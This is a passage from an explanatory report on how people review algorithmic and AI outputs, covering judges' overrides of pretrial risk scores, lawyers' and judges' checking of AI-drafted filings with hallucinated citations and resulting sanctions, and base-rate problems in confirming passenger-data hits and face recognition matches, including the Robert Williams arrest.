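The researchers estimated how often defendants released by the algorithm would miss court or be rearrested by comparing strict and lenient judges. Judges worked in rotation, and defendants arrested at the same time and place came before whoever was on duty, so strict and lenient judges saw similar people. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, some judges release 80% and 14% of those released miss court or are rearrested. For judges who release 90%, the figure is 16%. Extending that trend in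 a straight line to a judge who releases everyone gives 18%, which is the estimate for an algorithm that would release everyone below that score.

On this comparison, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Their overrides raised the average misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of all judges would have done better by overriding at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. The abstract of the version by Angelova and colleagues in the *Review of Economic Studies* gives the same 90% and 10% figures.

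These figures rely heavily on extending the line. Without doing so, and allowing that the detained defendants might all have behaved well or all have behaved badly, the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Several other ways of extending the line gave similar answers, which is reassuring, but they all use the same differences between judges.

The better judges were no more experienced than the others and did not differ from them in politics or in how many people they released, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues and for defendants with similar records, so their advantage probably came from facts the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges gave more weight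 to demographic factors such as race. They also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, and detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. But the better judges were only 10% of about 60, or around six people, so these differences are more useful for guiding further research than for choosing reviewers.

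Judges looked better than an algorithm in Wisconsin and worse than one in another city, but the two studies covered different tools and judges and measured different things. In Dane County, the researchers tested the PSA's recommendations as they stood, including the county's choice of cut-off. A strict cut-off leads to needless bail even if the predictions behind it are good. Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of the cut-off by matching release rates, so their result is about who can better tell risky defendants from safe ones. An algorithm could do well on that test and still make poor recommendations because its cut-off was badly set.

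### What happens when a state brings in scores

Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores from June 2011. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study found that judges set bail quite differently at first, but releases rose only slightly and judges then drifted back towards their old habits. Stevenson compared results for defendants as a whole before and after the law, so she did not have to guess what any one defendant would have done. However, other changes during the same period could also have affected the results.

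Albright used the same law to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Judges could already see each defendant's risk level before June 2011. The new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% relative to high-risk cases, where no such recommendation applied. Some of that rise could have come from judges starting to use risk levels they had previously ignored, but Albright estimates that judges were already using them in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the other 20% or so, the recommendation alone raised decisions without money bail by 30–40% among defendants close to the high-risk cut-off.

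The recommendation had an effect even when the prediction gave the judge no new information. For people charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright's explanation is that judges are more willing to be lenient because whoever designed the recommendation shares the blame if a release goes wrong.

Fear of blame also seems to push judges towards following recommendations to detain. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow such recommendations just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

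Kentucky judges differed in how often they followed the new recommendations. In a March 2024 version of the paper, Albright reported that this widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, with white defendants gaining more of the lenient decisions. The abstract of the 2025 version omits this finding. Such a gap can open even if every judge treats both groups alike, provided the judges who most often follow lenient recommendations see mostly white defendants. Because the study measures what judges decided, missing outcomes do not affect it, but it also cannot show whether the extra leniency was wise.

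Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing. In the published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. Neither public safety nor the incarceration rate detectably improved. In a talk, Doleac (2019) gave an early estimate that a score just above the "low-risk" line made incarceration 6 to 7 percentage points more likely. Defendants just above and just below the line should be much alike, so comparing them gives a good measure of the score's effect on the sentence. The safety finding concerns overall results, so it does not require knowing what each prisoner would have done if free.

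The 2019 working paper of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* gives part of the reason. Youth raises the risk score, but judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending, and seemed to use the scores less over time. This leniency is an error if the only aim is to prevent crime. But a judge may reasonably think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old, or has more to lose from prison. Data on who reoffended cannot show whether an override made for these reasons was right.

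### Experiments with people who are not judges

Laboratory studies avoid the missing-outcome problem by using old cases in which the outcome is known. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict what real defendants would do before trial, sometimes with the help of a risk score. Even with the score, the workers predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the score's. The score also influenced them unequally, leading to higher risk estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. This was an early reason for researchers to test the person and the score together, since a fair score could still lead to unfair decisions.

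In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce such unfairness in parole decisions by telling people about the AI's bias. In their experiment, 48 Americans, not selected for expertise, granted or denied parole to people described in short profiles. The researchers took the profiles from COMPAS data, which records whether each person reoffended, and altered them so that Black and white candidates, and men and women, had the same criminal histories and rate of reoffending.

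Each participant worked under three conditions. They decided 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was and against whom. Both the recommendations and the charts were simulated. The AI was designed to recommend parole equally often for people who had reoffended and people who had not, so its recommendations were no help in predicting reoffending.

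The researchers measured unfairness as the gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates, regardless of which was higher. The average gap was 26.6 percentage points for people working alone, 16.7 with the AI, and 11.1 with the AI and the chart. The gap between men and women shrank similarly, from 24.5 to 17.2 to 11.0 points. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout.

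Most or all of this apparently large gain in fairness could come from the number of cases. Someone who judges four Black and four white candidates will often be more accurate on one group by chance, and this gap tends to shrink with more cases. An unbiased participant with a 60% chance of judging each case correctly would show an average gap of about 27 percentage points over 8 cases, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. These figures are close to the measured gaps. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation before the study that the unequal numbers of cases would not matter, but these figures suggest that they would. Repeating the study with the same number of cases in each condition would settle whether the gain is real.

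Another reported gain may have the same cause. The share of parole refusals that went to people who did reoffend rose from 45% for participants working alone to 63% with the chart. The 45% is an average of each participant's percentage, and many of those percentages were probably based on only a few refusals. Across all their refusals combined, the share must have been above half, because half the candidates had reoffended and participants working alone were right 60% of the time.

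The chart did not clearly make people less inclined to follow the AI. Participants agreed with the AI in 58.85% of cases without the chart and 56.61% with it, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.305$). Someone who ignored the recommendations would have agreed with about half of them, so participants were not following the AI closely in either condition. They rated the system's usability at 65 out of 100 with the chart and 73 without it. When asked which group the bias worked against, they answered correctly only 60% of the time.

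## Lawyers and judges checking AI-written text

A lawyer can check a brief from a language model against law reports, which record what courts have decided, whereas a judge who jails a defendant never learns what that person would have done if released. Yet briefs still reach court with hallucinations, which are false but plausible content generated by an AI system, such as a court case that does not exist. Invented cases are the best-known errors and the easiest to find, but a brief that cites only real cases can still misstate the law.

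### Five checks on one paragraph

Suppose a language model drafts this paragraph for a tenant suing her landlord for her deposit. The law and the cases are invented.

> In *Harlow v. Pine Court* (2011), the court held that a landlord who misses the 30-day deadline forfeits the deposit. The court in *Ortega v. Lakeside Homes* (2014) wrote that the deadline "admits of no excuse". Under *Bellwether v. Marsh* (2009), the deadline applies even if the tenant left no forwarding address. *Dunmore v. Carver* (1998) established that the tenant need not prove any loss.

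| Check | How to do it | What it finds here |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Look up the citation | There is no *Harlow* |
| Does the quotation match? | Search the decision for the words | *Ortega* is real but does not contain the phrase |
| Does the case support the point? | Read the decision | The tenant in *Bellwether* had left an address, so the court never decided this point |
| Is it still good law? | Use a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a case | A higher court overruled *Dunmore* in 2015 |
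| What is missing? | Know the client's file and the other side's case | The landlord admitted in an email that he forgot the deadline, and the draft leaves this out |

A reviewer who only looks up the cases will remove *Harlow* but miss the other four errors. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) sets out a similar scheme for the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs a free database of court records. The project's software can compare a brief's citations with more than 18 million real citations, but it can't check whether a case supports the point it is cited for. A citator can make the fourth check quicker than the third, though the established citators require a subscription. The reviewer may also have to read the later decision, because it might have rejected a part of the case other than the one cited.

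The last check is for poor judgment about what to argue. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points they could have contested or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. No database can catch these mistakes, because nothing on the page is false. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice them.

### Why reviewers stop early

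A lawyer writing without AI normally reads a case before describing it. When AI writes the draft, the description comes first, so reading the case becomes a separate task, and the draft looks complete even if the lawyer skips it. Polished legal prose used to be some evidence that a person had read the case, but a language model produces equally polished prose whether or not the case supports it.

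The later checks also take up the time the AI was supposed to save. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases. Looking them all up takes half an hour at one minute each, and reading them takes ten hours at 20 minutes each. If the AI saved eight hours of drafting, a lawyer who reads every case loses time overall, unless they would have had to read some of them anyway.

People also seem to be worse at finding errors of meaning. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants caught most misspelt or invented numbers but missed most errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. The participants were not lawyers. Lawyers should do better in their own field, but they still have to open a case to see that a draft misstates it.

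A lawyer's corrections to a brief can leave false statements of law in place, as a Delaware dispute over legal fees shows. On 27 January 2026, the defendants pointed out that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version the next day. According to the judge's order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the new version removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements. One of them attributed a principle about the financial interests of fiduciaries, people who must act in others' interests, to a 2002 decision. That decision was about using company money for personal benefit and did not contain the principle.

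Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He had given the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check, then filed the brief without verifying the cases himself.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

American court rules put duties of oversight on the reviewer personally, whereas European law puts most of them on the reviewer's employer or the system's supplier. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a document to a federal court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments are "warranted by existing law" or by a serious argument for changing the law. The rule also binds people without a lawyer, as Robertson, a federal magistrate judge, reminds them in the guidelines *Candor, Accuracy,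 and Responsibility in Court Filings*.

Courts judge that inquiry objectively, by what was reasonable at the time of signing, so honest ignorance is no defence. Because the rule concerns the inquiry rather than the result, a lawyer who reads a difficult case carefully and misunderstands it may have complied. A lawyer who files an AI draft without reading it may be in breach even if every citation is correct, although the breach is unlikely to be discovered.

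The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies the profession's ethical rules to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers must reasonably understand what a tool can and cannot do, and how much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task. A list of ideas for questioning a witness needs less checking than a brief. Managers should also set clear policies and train their staff. The opinion is advisory, since each state makes its own binding rules.

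In June 2025, the High Court in England dealt with two cases together in *Ayinde*. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's research, must check the results against authoritative sources. It referred the lawyers to their regulators. The court thought the barrister's conduct could justify contempt proceedings but decided not to start them.

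A lawyer may use AI without intending to. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary case, apparently taken from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

Disclosure rules are hard to apply. Some American judges require lawyers to declare any use of AI, but the main legal databases have used it to rank search results for decades, according to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026). The judge also learns from a declaration only that a lawyer used AI, not whether anyone read the cases.

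In 2023, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed requiring lawyers to certify that a person had checked any AI-generated text. Many lawyers replied that they were already responsible for accuracy, and the court dropped the proposal in June 2024. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a 2026 change to a state's court rules that requires verification that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". That wording clearly covers invented cases and wrong references, but it is less clear whether it covers a real case cited for the wrong point.

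### Penalties from 2023 to 2026

The first widely known penalty came in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. His lawyers cited at least six non-existent decisions that ChatGPT had generated in their filings. When the airline and the judge questioned the decisions, the lawyers supplied apparent copies, also generated by ChatGPT. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to write to their client and to every judge named on a fake opinion. Charlotin's database of such rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*, notes that the judge penalized the lawyers partly for defending the cases after others had challenged them.

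Courts still consider it important that lawyers are honest after a mistake, but they are less willing to excuse the mistake itself. The Fifth Circuit ruled in 2026 that ignorance of the risk is no longer an excuse, if it ever was one. In February a federal judge in Ohio held two lawyers in contempt, imposed $7,500 in sanctions and referred them for discipline, according to Mealey's *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To 'Most Egregious' Rule Violations Ever Seen* (2026). Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a Massachusetts federal court removed a lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. On 3 June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended two immigration lawyers, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

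Five days later, a Mississippi judge penalised the lawyers on both sides of a case. Tom Withers, a lawyer, was suing the city of Aberdeen over legal fees. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who drafted its filings and a local lawyer who also signed them. The *Sanctions Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi lists six citations to non-existent cases, four in the city's filings and two in Withers's. One out-of-state lawyer had used AI for research and the other for drafting, and neither had checked the authorities. The local lawyers admitted that they had not reviewed the filings they had signed.

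Judge Sharion Aycock found all four lawyers in breach of Rule 11. She held the drafters more responsible, but ruled that the local lawyers could not delegate their duty to a colleague. She called the case a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubber-stamp" (404 Media, *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI*). She removed all four from the case, imposed fines totalling $8,000 and barred the two drafters from practising in her district's court for two years (Mealey's, *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI*, 2026).

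The adversarial system gives each side a strong reason to find the other's mistakes, but here neither side caught the other's invented cases. All four lawyers first learned of them from the judge, who had tried to look them up. Lawyers who don't read their own side's citations may not read the other side's either.

Fear of punishment did not reliably change behaviour. One of the drafters appeared before Judge Aycock in January 2026 to explain herself. Two months later, in a Louisiana bankruptcy court, she filed two documents containing invented cases and statutes. That court also sanctioned her.

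Courts disagree about how severely to treat a lawyer who signs someone else's draft. In the *Lexos* case in February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five of a company's lawyers had breached Rule 11 by signing, but released one from further sanctions. In November a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach and issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Taking responsibility seems a good reason for leniency. Late delivery is a weaker one, because a lawyer who has no time to check a document can refuse to sign it.

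Firms can protect themselves from sanctions more easily than their lawyers can. In November 2026, the judge in the Delaware fee dispute ordered the lawyer who signed the brief to pay $2,500 personally. She spared his firm because it already required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. Brinsa observes that the training protected the firm but did not prevent the faulty brief. One case is limited evidence about training, and the public would not see errors that the firm's lawyers corrected before filing.

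### Counting the errors that courts catch

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin had recorded 2,334 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings worldwide by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 involving licensed lawyers. The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, and does not consider the total large.

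The latest figures may still rise. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May and gained 879 over the next six months. Of these, only 493 date from the third and fourth quarters. The other 386 date from June or earlier, and Charlotin probably found some of them late.

A more serious limitation is that Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, apart from a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database therefore misses errors that nobody notices or that a judge ignores. Invented cases are the easiest errors to notice and prove, so they probably make up a larger share of the database than of all errors.

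The count could therefore fall while the number of errors rises. Suppose that in one year lawyers file 1,000 briefs with an invented case and 1,000 that misstate a real one. Courts notice half of the invented cases but only one in twenty of the misstatements, so the database gains 550 entries. The next year, better tools cut the briefs with invented cases to 200, but wider use of AI doubles the briefs with misstatements to 2,000. The database gains only 200 entries, although faulty briefs have risen from 2,000 to 2,200.

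The count also can't show how risky AI is compared with ordinary work, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI or how many errors lawyers make without it. Penalties don't show how common each kind of error is either, because judges base them partly on a lawyer's honesty and record.

Other counts use different definitions. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) includes suspected as well as confirmed cases. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems.

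One of those 25 involved no legal citation. A police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked for a victim statement that would make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. None of the five checks would help with such a statement. A reviewer could compare the statement with the transcript, but only the witness can confirm that it says what she means.

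### How often legal AI tools are wrong

Testing the tools directly avoids the problem of undetected errors, because researchers examine every answer. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial legal research tools that retrieve real documents before writing an answer. The tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so many of these answers would have passed a check only for whether the cases existed.

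Magesh and colleagues tested the products in 2024, and today's models are much stronger, so error rates are probably lower now. They also assessed the tools' answers before any lawyer had reviewed them. At an error rate of 17%, a lawyer who asks ten questions has about an 84% chance of getting at least one faulty answer, if the errors are independent.

In a controlled trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues gave senior law students six realistic tasks, such as drafting a persuasive letter. Students worked without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview model, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources. Both tools improved the quality of the work and raised productivity by 34% to 140% in five of the six tasks. Students using o1-preview produced some extra hallucinations, while those using Vincent AI produced about as many as students without AI.

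The gains fit Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people do better with AI at creating something than at choosing between set options. The trial's participants were students who knew that researchers would assess their work, so it doesn't show how well practising lawyers check a draft when tired. But it suggests that the choice of tool can reduce errors before the review starts.

### When the error is in the judge's order

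An error in a judge's order takes effect immediately, whereas an error in a brief affects the result only if it gets past the opposing lawyers and the judge. In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew orders after their staff had used generative AI. According to MeriTalk, the errors lawyers had reported in the orders included references to people who were not parties to the case, misquoted laws and wrong accounts of how earlier cases had ended.

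Wingate's July 2025 order temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in schools and colleges. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case and cited statements from four people who, the Fifth Circuit later wrote, "may not even exist". To catch these errors, a reviewer had to compare the draft with the court's own file, because looking up case law would not have revealed them.

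The state's lawyers reported the problems two days later. Wingate removed the order from public view and replaced it with a corrected version, which carried the original date and still cited a non-existent case. He called the errors "clerical" and refused to restore the original to the record. He later explained that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity for an early draft, which had reached the public record without his chambers' usual review.

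On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit cancelled a later injunction by Wingate in the same dispute and ordered a different judge to take over. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, notes that the court imposed no sanction. A lawyer who had filed the same text could have faced a fine and a disciplinary referral. Much of the burden fell on the parties, who now have to argue part of the case again before the new judge.

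The federal judiciary sent its courts interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, but the public learned of it only in October. It recommends that judges and staff independently verify AI output. Under the guidance, they remain accountable for work done with AI. It also warns against delegating "core judicial functions" such as deciding cases, and advises extreme caution with new legal questions, according to FedScoop's *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails*. The guidance is voluntary, and courts need only consider whether to disclose their use of AI.

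New York's state courts adopted a firmer interim policy in October 2025. It limits judges and staff to approved AI tools, bars them from entering confidential information into public ones and calls for training. Elsewhere, training is patchy. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) reports that the National Center for State Courts, which advises American courts, said in June 2026 that it knew of no state court system that had specifically required AI training for judges. Some individual courts require it, including those in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties. Each of the 94 federal districts sets its own policy.

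In a Northwestern University survey that Law360 cites, 60% of the federal judges who took part had already used AI in their judicial work. The 13 judges interviewed for NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI*, all early adopters, agreed that judges must remain "the deciders". How far they do so in practice depends partly on whether they form a view before reading the AI's draft. Judges have long signed opinions that their clerks drafted, but a clerk can explain which cases they read and why they left an argument out. If a language model wrote the clerk's draft, the judge may have to go back to the cases and the file to find out.

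## Officers and analysts confirming matches and alerts

Border agencies, police forces and computer security teams use software to search huge numbers of cases for the few that are dangerous. Because harmless cases far outnumber dangerous ones, most of the software's flags can be false even when it classifies almost every case correctly. An officer or analyst then has to decide which flags are real.

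### Why most flags are false

Suppose 100,000 travellers pass through an airport and the police want 10 of them. A matching system catches 90% of the wanted travellers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. A reviewer checks every flag, confirms 95% of the true ones and clears 90% of the false ones.

| | Wanted | Not wanted | Share wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All travellers | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
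| Flagged by the system | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Confirmed by the reviewer | 8.55 | 10 | 46% |

Only about 9 of the 109 flags are correct. Of the flags that the reviewer confirms, slightly under half are correct. The main reason is the low base rate, which is the share of all cases examined that involve what the system is looking for. Overall accuracy hides the problem, because this system is right about 99.9% of travellers, but one that never flagged anybody would be right about 99.99%.

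Each check multiplies the odds that a flag is right by how much more often it passes a wanted traveller than a harmless one:

$$\frac{10}{99{,}990} \times \frac{0.90}{0.001} \times \frac{0.95}{0.10} \approx 0.86$$

That means 0.86 right flags for every wrong one, so 46% of the confirmed flags are right. If the police wanted 100 of the travellers instead of 10, about 90% would be right, with the same system and the same reviewer. If they wanted only one, 8% would be right. A police force therefore can't judge from a supplier's test results how far to trust a flag unless it also has some idea how many of the people it scans are wanted.

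Review is much more likely to help here than with a risk score that is usually right. Only 8% of these flags are right, so review reduces errors if the share of false flags cleared is more than 0.09 times the share of true flags cleared. For this reviewer, it is 18 times. But the reviewer sees only flagged travellers, so review can't catch the one wanted person among the 99,891 who weren't flagged.

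A second reviewer as good as the first would raise the share of confirmed flags that are correct from 46% to 89%, if the two made their mistakes independently. Shared mistakes would reduce that gain, as they would in the AI Act's two-person check for biometric matches. Both reviewers may also get used to dismissing flags, since 11 in every 12 are false, much as people pay less attention when a system rarely makes errors.

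### Hits in air passenger data

In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether a system whose flags were mostly wrong was lawful. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send passengers' booking records to a national passenger information unit. The unit's software compares them with databases and with preset criteria, such as travel patterns. A staff member must review any hit before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, had challenged the Belgian law that applied the directive.

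The Court of Justice of the European Union cited a European Commission document covering 2018 and 2019, when individual review found that at least five in six of the people identified by automated processing were false matches. The Court still upheld the directive by interpreting it narrowly. It held that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check that follows.

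The Court therefore required each unit to have clear and objective review criteria, so that staff can establish whether a hit concerns someone who may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the system discriminates. If the review leaves no reasonable suspicion, the unit may not pass the case on. It must also keep records of the review. An authority that receives a case may not make a seriously harmful decision based on the automated result alone and must, where applicable, prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's. Under VioGén's rules, by contrast, a Spanish officer can raise a risk level but can't lower it.

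The person affected must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court. The authorities don't necessarily have to reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. If the person sues, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision. The person must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at risk.

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* that a five-in-six error rate should be enough on its own to show that the system is unsuitable. The rate is high, but it isn't enough to judge the system by. The imaginary airport system has a higher error rate, with 11 of every 12 flags wrong, and still finds nine of the ten wanted travellers. To judge the real system, readers would also need to know how many dangerous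 people it finds, how many it misses, and what happens to wrongly flagged travellers while staff check them.

The five-in-six figure also depends on the reviewers being right, because it counts the hits they rejected and leaves out any false matches they confirmed. The airport reviewer rejects about 90 of the 109 flags, or 83%, which is almost exactly five in six. An agency that counted only those rejections would conclude that the remaining sixth were real, when more than half of them are false. It could learn this only by following up the confirmed cases.

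The Court also barred units from using self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review", because the directive requires criteria set in advance. The Court reasoned that it might be impossible to understand why such a program had produced a hit. Individual review could then become redundant, and the person affected could lose any effective way to challenge the result.

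The wording of the ban may not cover a model that learns from data once and then stays fixed, because such a model doesn't change its own criteria. But a reviewer could find its hits just as hard to understand, which is a problem on the Court's own reasoning.

### Picking a face from a list

A police face search starts with a probe image, often a still from a security camera. Software compares it with stored photographs, such as mugshots, and ranks the most similar faces in a candidate list. An examiner looks through the list and either selects one person as an investigative lead or reports that there is none. A detective is then supposed to look for other evidence before asking for an arrest warrant.

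The software can list the closest faces even if the culprit's photograph isn't in the database. The relevant base rate is therefore how often the photograph is there, which the police usually don't know. Suppose it is there in 50 of 100 searches. The examiner finds the culprit in 30 of them, selects a lookalike in 10 and reports no lead in 10. In the other 50 searches, the examiner selects a lookalike 15 times. Of the 55 leads, 25 point to an innocent person. A larger database is more likely to include the culprit but also tends to contain closer lookalikes.

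Comparing unfamiliar faces is harder than most people expect. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports error rates of up to 20% even with good photographs taken in uniform light with a similar pose and expression. People do worse under time pressure, and over a long session they get worse at noticing that two faces belong to different people. Participants in the study also saw pairs of faces already labelled "same" or "different", as if by a computer, and made more mistakes when the label was wrong.

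Experience doesn't reliably make officers better at matching faces. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested officers who issue Australian passports. The officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. They were no more accurate than students. A few officers did very well, but neither training nor length of service explained which ones.

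Candidate lists are harder still, because the software has already removed the faces that are easy to reject. The Australian Passport Office uses such lists to look for people who have applied under more than one name. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on lists of faces that an algorithm had selected from a large passport database. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, although a group of specialist facial examiners was about 20 percentage points more accurate.

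These errors include missing the right face as well as choosing a wrong one, so they don't show how often a search would lead to a false accusation. A police examiner may have more time for each list, but the passport photographs were probably better than many of the security camera stills that police have to work with.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit* quotes the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented him, as saying that his was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest in the United States to follow a false face match.

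The probe image was grainy and badly lit, and the thief was not looking at the camera. After the software suggested Williams, a security contractor who had seen only the video of the theft picked him out of a set of photographs. A magistrate then approved an arrest warrant. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the lawsuit alleged that the detective misled the magistrate by omitting information from the warrant application. It also alleged that the city had no policy on face recognition at the time and had not trained its officers in the risks.

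At least three people could have stopped the arrest after the software made its suggestion: the contractor, the detective and the magistrate. None had good independent evidence. The contractor compared Williams with the same poor video, and the magistrate saw only what the detective had written.

The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) quotes a former Detroit police chief, James Craig, who said the technology would misidentify people 96% of the time if the police used it by itself. His figure was a rough estimate, not a test result, and a list that is right 4% of the time could still help an investigation. But if an examiner were as accurate as the imaginary airport reviewer, only 28% of the leads they confirmed would be right.

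The city paid Williams $300,000, ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reports, and agreed to new rules. The main ones appear in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024).

| Stage | What Detroit requires |
|---|---|
| Search | A still image of suitable quality, and a violent crime or first-degree home invasion |
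| Lead | Two examiners and a supervisor sign off |
| Photo lineup | Reliable evidence against the suspect besides the match; a witness who saw the culprit in person; an officer who doesn't know which photograph shows the suspect |
| Arrest or warrant | Independent evidence besides the match and the lineup; written approval from two commanding officers |
| Warrant application and charges | The lead report goes with the warrant request, and to the prosecutor if charges follow |

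Under these rules, the police could not have run the search that led to Williams, because shoplifting is not on the list of crimes. The report must also describe any flaws in the probe image and any changes made to it, and state how many other photographs of the same person the database holds and when each was taken. If the software ranked one old photograph of a man highly but none of his five newer ones, an examiner can see that the resemblance may be due to chance features of that photograph.

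A falsely matched person often looks like the culprit, so a witness may pick that person for the same reason the software did. The rules on lineups address this problem. Suppose witnesses pick the real culprit 60% of the time and a randomly chosen innocent suspect 10% of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If witnesses pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A detective who treats a lookalike found by software like a randomly chosen suspect will think the case is much stronger than it is.

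Detroit also had to audit arrests and warrants that followed face searches between 2017 and August 2023 and tell prosecutors about those that lacked independent evidence. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and the city may not propose weakening the new protections before then.

### Wrongful arrests since then

A face recognition match followed by a lineup identification is still enough for an arrest in some places. In August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, for allegedly trying to lure a child at a McDonald's more than 300 miles away. A sheriff's office employee had run grainy surveillance photographs through a face recognition program, and a restaurant worker had picked Dillon out of a lineup. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) says the police obtained their warrant on that evidence alone. Prosecutors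 later dropped the charges.

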